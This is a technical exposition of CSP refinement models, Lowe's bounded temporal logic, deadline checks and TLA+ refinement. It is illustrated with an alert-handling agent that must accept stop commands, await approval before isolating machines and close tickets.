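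Stopping an agent may also fail to stop actions it has already started elsewhere. If an isolation is under way on another machine when the agent halts, the rule "no isolation after a stop" may hold in the model even though the network changes a second later. A modeller can represent the start and end of the call as separate events and decide which the rule forbids.

### Agents that never settle

The stable failures model records refusals only when a system has no internal actions available, so hiding events can mask a failure. Suppose the modeller treats searches as internal and hides them, which CSP writes as SELECTIVE \ {search}. The hidden searches can repeat forever, so the agent never reaches a stable state before it receives a stop. The model records no refusals until then, and the check against READY succeeds, although SELECTIVE failed it before the searches were hidden.

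An agent with no stop event at all can pass in the same way:

DEAF = search → DEAF

Once its searches are hidden, DEAF never does anything visible, so its only trace is the empty one. It also never settles, so it has no stable failures. It therefore refines every specification in this model. STOP fails the check against READY because it settles at once and refuses the stop command. The stable failures model can therefore detect an agent that has settled and does nothing, but not one that is endlessly busy with hidden actions.

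Laveaux and colleagues give a similar example with a cash machine. The specification lets a customer request 20, which the machine pays either as one note of 20 or as two of 10. In one implementation, the machine polls the bank to find out whether the account covers the withdrawal, and the polling may never end. This implementation passes the stable-failures check, but they note that the endless polling may look like a deadlock to the customer.

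The failures-divergences model closes the gap by recording divergences as well. A trace is a divergence of P if P can run internally forever after that trace or after some beginning of it. The model then treats P as chaotic, meaning that it might do or refuse anything from that point on. The set failures⊥(P) accordingly contains the stable failures of P together with every pair (s, X) in which s is a divergence. Refinement again has two conditions:

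Spec ⊑FD System means failures⊥(System) ⊆ failures⊥(Spec) and divergences(System) ⊆ divergences(Spec)

READY has no divergences, so DEAF and SELECTIVE with hidden searches now fail. ATTENTIVE with hidden searches also fails, because nothing in the model limits how long the searching lasts. Capping the number of searches fixes this. For example, if the agent can search at most three times before it has to offer confirm, it must eventually settle. ATTENTIVE then passes if it offers stop alongside confirm. SELECTIVE still fails, but now because it can settle without offering stop.

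Treating divergence as chaos is strict on the system but lenient on the specification. A specification that can diverge permits everything from that point on. *CSP Refinement* recommends this as a way to say "don't care", but a modeller can also do it by accident. When Laveaux and colleagues use the polling cash machine as the specification, the original machine passes the failures-divergences check even though it pays out notes of 10, which the polling machine never does. It is therefore worth checking the specification for divergence as well. (Divergence also has a use in testing some "eventually" requirements, though not through simple refinement checks.)

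FDR can check divergence separately, using a specification that may do or refuse anything but never diverges. The University of Oxford manual advises running this check first and then checking the other requirements in the traces or stable failures model, because failures-divergences checks are slower and benefit less from extra processor cores. Both checks must hide the same events. ATTENTIVE is free of divergence while its searches are visible, but this does not show that it remains so when they are hidden.

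The tools for these checks can also be wrong. Laveaux and colleagues found that an earlier published algorithm for failures-divergences refinement was incorrect. Cocotec's *Release Notes* (2020) list a bug, fixed in September 2017, that made one of FDR's compression functions mark divergent processes as divergence-free. A user who relied on that function could have missed a divergence.

### Stop now, or after the next event

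Some tool calls cannot be interrupted, so a developer might accept an agent that cannot stop during a call if it can stop straight afterwards. The requirement then becomes "stop is available now or after the next event". Lowe showed that the stable failures model cannot express this kind of requirement, even for systems that never diverge. The result surprised him because, in his experience, the model could nearly always capture safety and liveness properties.

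Write a for the event that should be available. The formula is then available a ∨ X available a, and each half rules out very little:

- "a is available now" rules out only failures with an empty trace and a refusal set that contains a.
- "a is available after the next event" rules out only failures with a one-event trace and a refusal set that contains a.

The "or" permits any failure that at least one half permits. No failure has both an empty trace and a one-event trace, so the formula permits everything and every process passes.

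One such process is b → STOP, which violates the requirement because it offers only b at first and nothing afterwards, so a is never available. If the only events are a and b, its two largest failures are (⟨⟩, {a}) and (⟨b⟩, {a, b}). The first does not violate the requirement on its own, because a might still become available after b. The second does not either, because it does not record whether a was available at the start. Together they seem to show a violation, but a refinement check compares failures one at a time.

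Even comparing them all together would not be enough, as these two agents show:

KEEPS = (isolate → stop → STOP) ⊓ (isolate → STOP □ stop → STOP)
BREAKS = (isolate → STOP) ⊓ (isolate → stop → STOP □ stop → STOP)

Both agents can refuse stop at the start, and both can refuse it after isolating a machine. In KEEPS, these refusals belong to different branches, so an agent that refuses stop at first always accepts it after the isolation. In BREAKS, both refusals belong to the first branch, so the operator may be unable to stop the agent at either point. The two agents have the same stable failures, so no specification in the stable-failures model can accept one and reject the other.

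A refusal trace keeps the information that a stable failure loses. It alternates refusals and events, so it records what the system refused before each event. The process b → STOP has this refusal trace:

⟨{a}, b, {a, b}⟩

The process refused a, performed b, and then refused both events. This single record contradicts both halves of the formula, so b → STOP fails it. BREAKS has the corresponding refusal trace, ⟨{stop}, isolate, {isolate, stop}⟩, but KEEPS does not.

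In the refusal traces model, refusals still count only in stable states. If a system performs an event before it becomes stable, the refusal trace has a blank, written •, before that event. A system refines a specification if every refusal trace of the system is also a refusal trace of the specification. A system that never becomes stable and never performs a visible event passes every such check, so this model also needs a separate divergence check.

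The original stop requirement doesn't need refusal traces, because a single refusal of stop after any trace violates it, and a stable failure can record that. Refusal traces become necessary when a requirement allows a refusal at one point in a run depending on what the system offers at another point.

### What current tools support

FDR no longer supports refusal traces. According to the University of Oxford's *Changes from 2.83 to 2.90* (2012), FDR2 gained them in version 2.90 under the name "refusal testing". FDR3 was a complete rewrite without them, though its release note of December 2013 said the missing models would return. They are still missing from version 4.2.7 of May 2020, the newest in Cocotec's list, whose manual lists only traces, failures and failures-divergences as models for refinement assertions. FDR2 is no longer online, and the University of Oxford's *FDR3 Released* says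 to email for a copy.

| Model | What one record contains | A question about the alert agent | FDR 4.2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | the events performed | Can it isolate a machine without approval? | yes |
| Stable failures | a trace and what the system refuses after it | Once it settles, does it always accept a stop? | yes |
| Failures-divergences | as above, plus the traces after which the system may never settle | Can hidden searches keep it busy forever? | yes |
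| Refusal traces | what the system refused before each event | Does it accept a stop now or after the next event? | no |

One alternative is ProB, which accepts refinement assertions for refusals, with or without divergence. Another is to stay with FDR4 and make refusals visible as events, using a construction by Mestel and Roscoe. For each event a, they add a second event a′ and use the priority operator so that a′ can happen only when the system has settled and is refusing a. The event a′ leaves the system's state unchanged. In the extended system, b → STOP has the trace ⟨a′, b, a′⟩, and an ordinary trace specification can forbid that trace.

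Constructions of this kind provably turn refinement in the refusal traces model, and in several others, into trace refinement. The result is no longer a simple refinement check, because the system under test carries extra events, but it lets a developer use a current release of FDR to check the one-step grace period for a stop command.

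## Temporal formulas and deadlines that translate into refinement checks

Lowe devised a translation from temporal formulas to specification processes, so developers can check a formula by refinement without writing a specification such as READY by hand. The translation covers what Lowe calls the bounded, positive fragment of temporal logic. This fragment can express "within n steps" but not "eventually". For many agent requirements, "within n steps" is closer to what people want.

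### What the fragment contains

In the grammar of the fragment, a is any event and φ any formula:

φ ::= true | false | a | ¬a | available a | live | deadlocked | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | G φ | φ R φ

The formula a holds if the next visible event is a, while the formula available a requires only that the system offer a. A system is live if it is not deadlocked. The release operator, ψ R χ, requires χ to hold at every step up to and including the first step where ψ holds, or forever if ψ never holds.

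A developer can also write a ⇒ φ, which is short for ¬a ∨ (a ∧ φ). Lowe's requirement for the vending machines is G(coin ⇒ X(available tea ∧ available coffee)). VM1 satisfies it, and VM2 does not.

The fragment omits "eventually" and strong "until", which simple refinement checks cannot handle in general. It allows negation only in front of simple formulas such as a, because general negation would bring "eventually" back (F φ is equivalent to ¬G¬φ). Lowe sees little use for general negation anyway. For example, only STOP satisfies ¬available b, although the formula appears to require only that the system refuse b. Every other divergence-free system has records with no refusal noted before an event, and such a record cannot show that the system refused b. Developers usually want ¬b, which forbids b from happening next.

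Two of the four requirements on the alert agent, approval and stop, fit the fragment unchanged. "No isolation until approval" becomes approve R ¬isolate, and the stop requirement becomes G(available stop). The closure requirement contains "eventually", so it needs a deadline to fit the fragment. The possibility requirement cannot be expressed, because Lowe's logic describes single runs.

The fragment has also been useful for business workflows, which resemble the procedures that companies now give to agents. In *Property Specifications for Workflow Modelling*, Wong and Gibbons define a language of property patterns that generalises those of Dwyer and colleagues, and translate it into a bounded, positive fragment.

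### From a formula to a process

The translation starts by splitting a formula into what must hold now and what must hold next. Two equivalences do most of the work:

G φ ≡ φ ∧ X G φ
ψ R χ ≡ (χ ∧ X(ψ R χ)) ∨ (χ ∧ ψ)

The translation splits the formula into alternatives at each "or". When nothing is left to split, each alternative consists of simple formulas about the present and formulas about the next step, which begin with X. Each alternative becomes a state of an automaton. To find the states that can follow it, the translation removes the X from its next-step formulas and splits those in the same way. The process must end because a formula has only finitely many parts to combine.

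Lowe's example is φ = (X available a) R (available b). If b is a stop command and a is a command to undo the agent's changes, φ requires that the operator can stop the agent at every step until undoing becomes possible one event later. The equivalence for R turns φ into:

(available b ∧ X φ) ∨ (available b ∧ X available a)

The automaton has four states and can start in state 0 or state 1:

| State | Must hold now | Must hold next | Following state |
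|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | available b | φ | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | available b | available a | 2 |
| 2 | available a | nothing | 3 |
| 3 | nothing | nothing | 3 |

Each state then becomes a process, in which x ranges over all events:

SPEC0 = (STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → (SPEC0 ⊓ SPEC1))) □ b → (SPEC0 ⊓ SPEC1)
SPEC1 = (STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → SPEC2)) □ b → SPEC2
SPEC2 = (STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → SPEC3)) □ a → SPEC3
SPEC3 = STOP ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → SPEC3)

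The complete specification is SPEC0 ⊓ SPEC1. The first three processes have the same form as READY, and SPEC3 allows everything.

The process b → a → STOP passes because it offers b and then a, matching states 1 and 2. The process b → STOP fails because it refuses everything after b, when SPEC0 and SPEC1 must still offer b and SPEC2 must offer a.

For other simple formulas, the translation removes an event from the internal choice if a state forbids it, and removes STOP if a state requires the system to be live. If a state requires deadlock, the whole process is STOP.

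The awkward case is a ∧ available b, where a must come next although b is also available. No system can satisfy this in all its runs, because in some run the environment will choose b. But the translation cannot simply discard the formula, since it may be one half of an "or". The system a → STOP □ b → STOP, for example, satisfies (a ∧ available b) ∨ b. Lowe translates a ∧ available b as:

a → CHAOS □ b → div

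CHAOS here ranges over all events, and div only diverges. This specification permits b but allows no event or deadlock to be recorded after it. A system that never diverges must either perform another event or deadlock after b, so the check rejects any such system that can perform b here.

With this device, Lowe proved that for every formula φ in the fragment and every divergence-free system P, P satisfies φ if and only if Spec(φ) ⊑ P in the refusal traces model. The model matters because in the failures-divergences model the div would permit everything after b instead of nothing.

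### Size and tools

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but Lowe reports that it is normally much smaller and that the translation was effectively instantaneous on every example he tried. The program is still available from the University of Oxford's *BPTL to CSP compiler* page.

FDR4 can directly check formulas that don't contain "available". These formulas depend only on which events occur and whether the run ends in deadlock, and stable failures record both. Formulas that contain "available" may need the construction by Mestel and Roscoe.

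Another option is to give the formula directly to ProB, without building a specification process. *Model Checking under Refinement-closed Notions of Fairness and Its Application* (Williams, de Ruiter and Fokkink, 2012) shows how to translate Lowe's logic into ProB's. ProB counts internal steps as steps of a run, so Lowe's formula *a* becomes "internal steps until *a*". The formula *available a* becomes "internal steps until the system either has settled and offers *a*, or performs a visible event without having settled".

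### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Nikolaou and colleagues have a closure rule for their security plans and also write it with an unbounded "eventually". A deadline property instead requires a resolve or an escalate within n events of the ticket:

W(1) = resolve ∨ escalate
W(k) = resolve ∨ escalate ∨ (live ∧ X W(k − 1))
CLOSE(n) = G(ticket ⇒ X W(n))

The deadline check needs "live", which is easy to forget. In Lowe's logic, X φ means that φ holds after every possible next event, so a deadlocked system, which has no next event, satisfies it. In one test by Nikolaou and colleagues, a language model wrote a plan that opened a ticket and left it for the day shift. If the formal model of that plan stops after its last tool call, the plan would pass a deadline check that omitted "live".

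The corresponding specification is short enough to write by hand:

FREE = STOP ⊓ ticket → DUE(n) ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → FREE)
DUE(1) = resolve → FREE ⊓ escalate → FREE
DUE(k) = resolve → FREE ⊓ escalate → FREE ⊓ (⊓ᵧ y → DUE(k − 1))

Here x ranges over every event except ticket, and y over every event except resolve and escalate. DUE(k) means that k events remain, including the one that closes the ticket. The specification has n + 1 states.

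On the approval branch of AGENT, the count runs down like this:

| Last event | Events left if n = 4 | Events left if n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ticket | 4 | 3 |
| ask | 3 | 2 |
| approve | 2 | 1 |
| isolate | 1 | too late |
| resolve | closed in time | |

AGENT passes at n = 4. At n = 3, the check fails with the trace ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, ask, approve, isolate⟩, because the third event after the ticket is an isolation. The denial branch needs only three events (ask, deny and escalate), so an agent whose requests were always denied would also pass at n = 3.

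A developer may prefer to count from the alert, since an attacker can act before the ticket is opened. The approval branch then takes six events: confirm, ticket, ask, approve, isolate and resolve. AGENT passes at n = 6 and fails at n = 5.

If the agent can repeat search after the alert, no value of n passes, because the agent can perform n searches in a row and miss the deadline. The deadline of four events from the ticket still holds, because all the searching happens before the agent opens the ticket. Hiding the searches would make the check from the alert pass at n = 6 again, but the agent could then diverge, and Lowe's theorem does not apply to systems that diverge.

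Capping the number of searches solves the problem. With a cap of three per alert, the deadline from the alert is nine events. Loops in the plans that Nikolaou and colleagues check need a similar cap. Their translation always lets a loop run again, so a deadline that spans a loop fails for every n, even if the real loop would end after going through three attachments.

The stop requirement can also conflict with the deadlines. If the operator stops the agent while a ticket is open, an agent that obeys the requirement will accept only further stop commands, so it will never close the ticket and will fail every deadline. The developer can add the stop command to the "or" in each W(k), so that a stop ends the agent's obligation, but somebody else then has to close the ticket.

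### Whether deadlines are enough

Lowe does not regard the lack of "eventually" as a major shortcoming. He writes that he has never seen a case where an unbounded "eventually" was appropriate, rather than a bound of n steps. If a developer doesn't know the right n, Lowe suggests finding it by trial and error.

A deadline is preferable to a bare "eventually", which permits any finite delay. Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, give the example of an office door that must stay locked at night and must eventually open if there is a fire. A controller can satisfy both rules by leaving the door locked until morning. Closure has the same weakness, since an agent that closes a ticket next year satisfies it. Another advantage of a deadline is that a violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer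 Than Later*, observes that a response within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety".

In 2008, Lowe put the feasible limit for n at a few thousand. That figure is now mostly outdated. According to the University of Oxford manual, FDR can handle trillions of states on a cluster. Even a deadline of a million events gives at most about eight million pairs for the eight-state AGENT.

Trial and error also needs an upper limit on n. Lowe says that n need not exceed the diameter of the system's graph, but this limit is too low if "diameter" has its usual meaning, the greatest shortest-path distance between any two states. Suppose that after opening a ticket, an agent can write up to ten notes in a fixed order, skipping any of them, before it resolves the incident and starts again. It can get from any state to any other in at most three events, but it may take eleven events after opening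 the ticket to resolve the incident.

The deadline n never needs to exceed the agent's number of states, N. If the agent can perform N events after a ticket without closing it, it must have visited some state twice, and it can repeat that loop forever. A check that fails at n = N therefore fails for every larger n. So a finite, divergence-free agent satisfies the original closure requirement exactly when it meets some deadline, provided no fairness assumption rules out endless loops.

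### Where the deadline comes from

An agent's own limits can supply n. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each step of an agent's work a maximum number of attempts and lets a later failure send finished work back for repair. If the steps allow 12 attempts in total and the agent can send work back twice, it makes at most (2 + 1) × 12 = 36 attempts. An operator can calculate this limit before the run starts, although one attempt may contain several events.

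The limit on repairs has to cover the whole agent. Each repair restores the attempts of the steps it reruns, so if every step had its own repair limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever. A limit in the model is useful only if the running agent enforces it, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found six limits that their own project declared but never enforced.

Time spent waiting for people is harder to bound. AGENT meets its deadline of four events even if the incident team takes a month to answer, because no event occurs while the agent waits. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) sets limits in agent workflows on waits as well as on loops and external calls. For the alert agent, a timeout that leads to escalate would limit the wait for the incident team.

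Checking such a timeout requires a clock in the model. CSP can represent one with an event called tock, which marks each unit of time. If a tock is one second and the incident team has a day to answer, the agent's timer needs 86,400 values. That is manageable for one agent, but five agents with independent timers could have about 5 × 10²⁴ combinations. Counting in hours reduces this to about eight million but makes the deadline less precise.

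Heim and Dimitrova note that large bounds are often unavoidable when requirements on the same system involve different time scales. Expanding a bound such as "within 86,400 steps" into nested "next" operators creates a separate formula for every remaining step. They avoid this by keeping each bound as a countdown timer. However, their method generates a controller from a specification, so it does not directly speed up a refinement check of an existing agent.

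Counting events also becomes unreliable when several agents run concurrently. One copy of AGENT may open a ticket and then wait while another handles any number of alerts, so the check fails for every bound n if the specification counts all agents' events. The specification can instead count only the events of the agent that opened the ticket, but then passing the check no longer shows that this agent ever runs again.

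A deadline also ties the specification to one design. If a developer adds a harmless log entry between isolate and resolve, AGENT fails at n = 4, and someone must decide whether to raise the limit. A company that wants one closure rule for agents from several suppliers has a bigger problem, because for every n there is an acceptable agent that needs n + 1 events. Heim and Dimitrova mention a logic, prompt-LTL, in which the bound on an "eventually" can remain unknown. A simple refinement check can't leave the bound unknown, since its specification must fix n before anyone knows which agent it will be checked against.

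## Why "eventually" and "until" fall outside simple refinement checks

A specification without a deadline has to allow delays of every finite length. Lowe proved that, in a simple refinement check, any specification that allows all these delays also accepts an agent that delays forever.

### Lowe's proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a process SPEC captures "eventually resolve", so that a divergence-free agent P satisfies F resolve exactly when SPEC ⊑ P. Now take a family of agents that search n times, resolve the incident and stop:

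DELAY(0) = resolve → STOP
DELAY(n) = search → DELAY(n − 1)

Every agent in the family satisfies F resolve, however large n is. DEAF, the agent from the section on refusals that searches forever, does not. SPEC should therefore reject DEAF, but three steps show that it cannot:

1. SPEC must accept DELAY(n) for every n. Its traces therefore include n searches followed by a resolve, for every n.
2. Every prefix of a trace is also a trace, so SPEC's traces include n searches alone, for every n.
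3. Every trace of DEAF consists of n searches for some n. SPEC allows all of them, so DEAF passes.

Recording refusals makes no difference, because DELAY(n) and DEAF both refuse every other event before each search. Lowe carries out the proof in the refusal traces model, where the relevant record of DELAY(n) starts with n copies of ⟨Σ − {search}, search⟩. DEAF can produce only these beginnings and versions of them with smaller refusal sets.

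A bigger specification wouldn't help either, since the proof puts no limit on the number of states in SPEC. DEAF differs from the agents in the family only in its endless run, which no finite record contains. Even if the model recorded endless runs, SPEC could exclude this one only by picking n at the start from infinitely many possibilities, a choice FDR can't handle. If a process has finitely many options at each step and can perform n searches for every n, it can also search forever.

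The closure requirement falls outside simple refinement checks for the same reason. Here the family consists of agents that open a ticket, search n times and resolve the incident, and the agent that wrongly passes the check opens a ticket and searches forever.

Lowe connects this result to a more general one in Roscoe's *On the expressive power of CSP refinement* (2005), which uses topology to describe the properties that refinement can test. Roughly, two processes are close if they behave identically for many steps. A property is closed if, whenever processes that have it come arbitrarily close to some process, that process has it too. "Eventually resolve" isn't closed, because DELAY(n) agrees with DEAF for n steps. Roscoe proved that the closed properties are exactly those that a check F(P) ⊑ G(P) can express when F and G are uniformly continuous contexts (CSP expressions with a place for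 P). Uniform continuity means, roughly, that the first few steps of F(P) depend on a limited number of steps of P. Hiding breaks this condition, because any number of hidden steps can come before the next visible one.

### Strong and weak until

"Eventually q" is equivalent to "true until q" with the strong "until", so a simple check that could handle every strong "until" could also handle every "eventually". The proof also applies directly to ¬isolate U approve. If the agents in the family each end with an approval instead of a resolve, they all satisfy the formula. DEAF passes the check but violates the formula, because the approval never comes.

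The proof does not apply to the weak form of "until", ¬isolate W approve. DEAF satisfies this formula because it never isolates a machine, so it is not an error for a specification to accept DEAF.

A developer who needs strong until (p U q) can split it into weak until (p W q) and "eventually q" (F q). A trace check can then verify p W q, which is often the part that matters most for preventing harm, and only F q needs another method.

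Part of "eventually resolve" is within reach of a simple check as well. An agent can fail to resolve an incident by deadlocking first or by carrying on forever without resolving it. A stable failure can record the deadlock, so this specification rules it out:

WAIT = (⊓ₓ x → WAIT) ⊓ resolve → CHAOS(Σ)

Here x ranges over every event except resolve. STOP fails the check WAIT ⊑F P, and DEAF passes it. Any stricter simple check would reject some agent that does eventually resolve the incident.

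### Hiding events to expose an endless run

The remaining violation is an endless run without a resolve. Hiding every event except resolve turns such a run into a divergence, which the failures-divergences model records. Murray gives the check in this form:

resolve → div ⊑FD P \ (Σ − {resolve})

The specification must offer resolve and can't diverge before it. It diverges afterwards, and since this model treats divergence as chaos, the agent may then do anything. According to Murray, the check fails exactly when P can either perform other events forever without reaching resolve, so that P with those events hidden diverges, or deadlock before resolve, so that the hidden version refuses it.

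The check must both hide the searches and record divergences. DEAF doesn't diverge while its searches are visible, and once they are hidden, it passes every stable-failures check. Lowe gives the same construction in a model that combines refusal traces with divergences. Murray's version is more practical because FDR4 supports failures-divergences but not refusal traces.

AGENT fails this check. The incident team may deny every request, in which case the agent escalates one alert after another and never resolves any. This is acceptable behaviour, so "eventually resolve" is the wrong requirement for AGENT. For closure, resolving and escalating both count, so we rename both events to closed. The following check, which also comes from Lowe, then tests whether the agent closes tickets again and again without end:

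CYCLE = closed → CYCLE
CYCLE ⊑FD P \ (Σ − {closed})

| Agent | Behaviour once every event except closed is hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT | at most six hidden events before each closed | passes |
| AGENT with unlimited searches | can search forever, so it diverges | fails |
| AGENT with at most three searches per alert | at most nine hidden events before each closed | passes |
| AGENT with a team that may never answer | can settle after ask and refuse closed | fails |

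For the last row, a modeller who checks AGENT alone and hides approve and deny is assuming that somebody always answers, because hidden events happen without anyone's cooperation. To drop this assumption, the modeller has to combine AGENT with a model of a team that can stop answering, and only then hide the events.

Checks for "eventually" and "until" are not simple refinement checks, because they modify the agent. The agent still stays on the right-hand side of the refinement, so FDR doesn't have to normalise it.

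### Checking closure exactly

CYCLE is stricter than the closure requirement. An agent that searches forever without opening a ticket satisfies closure, because it leaves no ticket open, but it fails the check against CYCLE. An exact check should hide events only while a ticket is open.

To do this, the modeller gives every event y except closed a second version, y′, and lets the agent perform either version wherever it could perform y. A small controller runs alongside the agent and determines which version can occur:

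IDLE = ticket → BUSY □ closed → IDLE □ x → IDLE
BUSY = closed → IDLE □ y′ → BUSY

Here x stands for any event except ticket and closed, and y for any event except closed. The modeller then hides all the primed events. The combined system can diverge only if the agent can carry on forever with a ticket open. The specification has two states:

QUIET = STOP ⊓ ticket → OWED ⊓ closed → QUIET ⊓ (⊓ₓ x → QUIET)
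OWED = closed → QUIET

In QUIET, no ticket is open and the agent may do or refuse anything. In OWED, the agent must reach closed without diverging or deadlocking.

AGENT with unlimited searches now passes because it does all its searching before it opens a ticket, so the searches remain visible. It would fail if it could also search without limit after opening a ticket. This check needs no deadline, so a company could apply it to agents from different suppliers, provided they use the same events for opening and closing tickets.

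Such constructions don't work for every temporal formula. Lowe found them difficult to generalise and reports Roscoe's proof that no check of this kind can test F G a, which requires every event from some point on to be an a.

For the alert agent, an example is "eventually the agent does nothing but monitor". An agent violates this if searches keep recurring forever, even with long stretches of monitoring between them. To expose the violation, the combined system would have to diverge on such a run. But if the context has k states and a stretch of monitoring lasts longer than k events, the context must repeat a state during that stretch. It could then repeat the same loop of monitoring events forever, so the combined system would also diverge for an agent that meets the requirement by eventually only monitoring, and the check would wrongly reject that agent.

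### Agents whose runs end

Many agents carry out one task and finish, which makes "eventually" much easier to check. Suppose every run ends with a marked event, done, after which nothing else happens. "Eventually resolve" then means that resolve comes before done. This requirement has two parts:

- The agent never performs done before resolve, written ¬done W resolve.
- Every run reaches done.

The first part is a prohibition, so a trace check with a two-state specification can handle it. The second is itself an "eventually" requirement, so the difficulty remains, but a developer has to establish that requirement only once. After that, trace checks can handle every other "eventually" requirement on the agent.

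Here is a version of the alert agent that handles one alert:

TASK = alert → confirm → ticket → ask →
(approve → isolate → resolve → done → STOP □ deny → escalate → done → STOP)

The closure requirement becomes "no done while a ticket is open", and TASK satisfies it. If a plan opens a ticket and leaves it for the day shift, the check fails and returns the trace ⟨alert, confirm, ticket, done⟩ as a counterexample. A strong "until" becomes a weak one that also forbids done before the awaited event, so ¬isolate U approve becomes "neither isolate nor done may occur before approve".

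There are two ways to show that every run reaches done. If the agent has a fixed budget of events, one trace check can confirm that it never exceeds the budget, and a stable-failures check can confirm that it never deadlocks before done. TASK needs at most eight events, including done. If there is no known budget, the hiding check works here too:

done → STOP ⊑FD TASK \ (Σ − {done})

DEAF can't slip through, because it fails the termination check.

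This approach depends on the done event marking every way a run can end. If a crash or an operator's stop command ends a run early, done never occurs, and the trace check finds no violation even if a ticket is still open. The model has to include such endings so that either the termination check fails or the developer explicitly allows them. AGENT, which handles alerts indefinitely, has no done event. A developer could treat each alert as a separate run, but would then have to show that the agent finishes one alert before starting the next.

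### Which properties such checks can express

Murray determined the general limits of this approach. He describes a system by its finite observations. Each observation records the events in part of a run, along with the events the system was offering wherever it had settled before an event or at the end. He calls a property a safety predicate if every violation has a finite refutation, which is a finite set of observations such that any system with all of them violates the property.

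This is broader than Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety, in which a single run shows the violation. Murray's example is determinism, which SELECTIVE violates because it can both accept and refuse a stop at the same point. Showing the violation takes two observations, one of acceptance and one of refusal, since neither is a violation on its own.

Murray's Theorem 17 states that a property is a safety predicate if and only if some specification Spec, context G and model M of finite observations satisfy the following for every system P:

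P has the property ⇔ Spec ⊑M G(P)

The theorem covers divergence-free systems with finitely many options at each internal choice. Because G can be any context, the theorem also shows that no combination of hiding, renaming and running copies in parallel can capture "eventually resolve" if the model records only finite observations. For any finite set of observations of DEAF, there is an n large enough that DELAY(n) produces them all.

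To prove that every safety predicate has a refinement check, Murray builds a context for each refutation. The context runs one copy of P for each observation in the refutation, and the copies together produce a telltale behaviour only if P can produce all of those observations. G(P) makes an internal choice among these contexts, so the check fails if P matches any refutation.

Theorem 19 extends this to endless runs. Murray calls a property an infinite-traces predicate if every violation can be shown by finitely many finite observations and finitely many endless traces. "Eventually resolve" and closure both qualify, since one deadlock or one endless trace is enough to violate them. By the theorem, every infinite-traces predicate has a check of the form Spec ⊑ G(P) in a model that records divergences as well as Murray's detailed observations.

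The construction again uses copies of P, one for each endless trace in the refutation. A scheduler lets each copy in turn perform the next event of its trace, and the context hides all these events. If P can perform every trace in the refutation, the copies run forever and the combined system diverges; otherwise, it deadlocks.

Either construction can be infinite even if P is finite. A property may have infinitely many refutations, and the scheduler may have to store an endless trace that never repeats. The theorems therefore show which properties CSP refinement can express, but not which ones FDR can check. Murray leaves open which properties have finite checks. The hiding check for "eventually resolve" is finite, although infinitely many endless traces violate the property.

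Theorem 19 also covers F G a, which appears to contradict Roscoe's proof. The two results are probably consistent because Roscoe's concerns finite contexts, the kind Lowe was looking for, while Murray's allows infinite ones. Requirements that rely on fairness assumptions or possible futures can fall outside both theorems.

### Running LTL formulas through FDR

Another approach covers the whole of LTL, including F G a, as long as the formula refers only to events that occur. Michael Leuschel, Thierry Massart and Andrew Currie devised it, and Parisaca Vargas, Garis and colleagues, in *Model checking LTL formulae in RAISE with FDR*, automated a version of it for models written in another specification language. The method looks for a run that violates the formula:

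1. Negate the formula, so that it describes the violations.
2. Translate the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads endless runs and accepts those on which it visits an accepting state infinitely often.
3. Turn the automaton into a CSP process, the tester, which performs a special event, success, at each visit to an accepting state.
4. Run the tester in step with the agent and hide everything except success.
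5. Ask FDR whether the combination can perform any number of successes.

For closure, a violation is a run with a ticket that is never closed. With resolve and escalate again renamed to closed, a tester for such runs is:

TESTER = (any event) → TESTER □ ticket → STUCK
STUCK = success → (any event except closed) → STUCK

When a ticket opens, the tester can ignore it or guess that nobody will ever close it. If the guess is wrong, the tester blocks at closed and performs no further successes. The check puts the combined system on the left:

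SUC = success → SUC
(AGENT ∥ TESTER) \ Σ ⊑T SUC

Here Σ contains the agent's events but not success. On the approval branch, the tester can perform one success after each of ticket, ask, approve and isolate, and then it blocks. The combination never performs a fifth success, so the check fails, which means AGENT has no endless run with an open ticket. If the agent could search without limit after opening a ticket, the successes could continue forever and the check would succeed. As with deadlines, a finite agent that can reach any number of successes can also continue forever.

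A second check looks for deadlocks that violate the formula. The agent satisfies the formula only if both checks fail, so the results are easy to misread. Parisaca Vargas and colleagues point out that this also leaves the developer without a counterexample when the agent violates the formula, because FDR prints traces only for failed checks.

Lowe's main objection is that this method puts the agent on the left of the check, so FDR has to normalise it. The developer can rearrange the check to put a fixed process on the left, but FDR then has to normalise the combined system. The method therefore suits small agents with complicated temporal requirements better than large agents with simple ones. It also can't express "stop is always available", because its formulas refer only to which events occur.

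### Refinement that includes liveness

Refinement checks need these workarounds because of how CSP models record behaviour, not because refinement itself cannot express "eventually". In TLA+, Lamport's specification language, refinement covers liveness directly.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TLAPS-Bench*, explain that TLA+ describes both the system and its required properties in one temporal logic. A model of a system is a formula with the following form, where the square brackets also allow steps that leave the listed variables unchanged:

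Init ∧ G [Next]_vars

Init describes the initial states, and Next describes the permitted steps. The statement that a system has a property is an implication from the system's formula to the property's formula. Since a more abstract specification is also a formula, refinement is an implication too:

Agent ⇒ Abstract

An agent refines the abstract specification if every endless run that satisfies Agent also satisfies Abstract. Abstract can require that every open ticket is eventually closed, in which case an agent that has a run where a ticket stays open forever does not refine it.

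Lowe's proof doesn't apply to TLA+, because TLA+ compares infinite runs. The formula F resolve accepts every run in which a resolve follows any number of searches, but it rejects the run that consists only of searches. A formula can therefore reject an infinite run even if every finite beginning of that run also begins a run it accepts.

TLA+ models need a fairness assumption to satisfy most "eventually" requirements. The formula above allows steps that change nothing, so without this assumption it also allows the agent to do nothing forever.

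CSP records which events a process can refuse, but TLA+ runs do not. Lowe's two vending machines could therefore have the same visible runs in TLA+, and implication between formulas would then not distinguish them. A developer would have to state as a separate property that a stop command is available.

Model checkers can test TLA+ specifications, but only within the configuration the developer selects. The TLA+ Proof System instead checks deductive proofs, which can cover any number of agents or tickets. Writing such proofs has traditionally taken considerable expertise, but AI agents can now do some of the work. Cheng and colleagues collected 265 properties to prove, including safety, liveness and refinement properties, from 95 specifications of real systems and protocols. The best model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of a subset of 70 properties.

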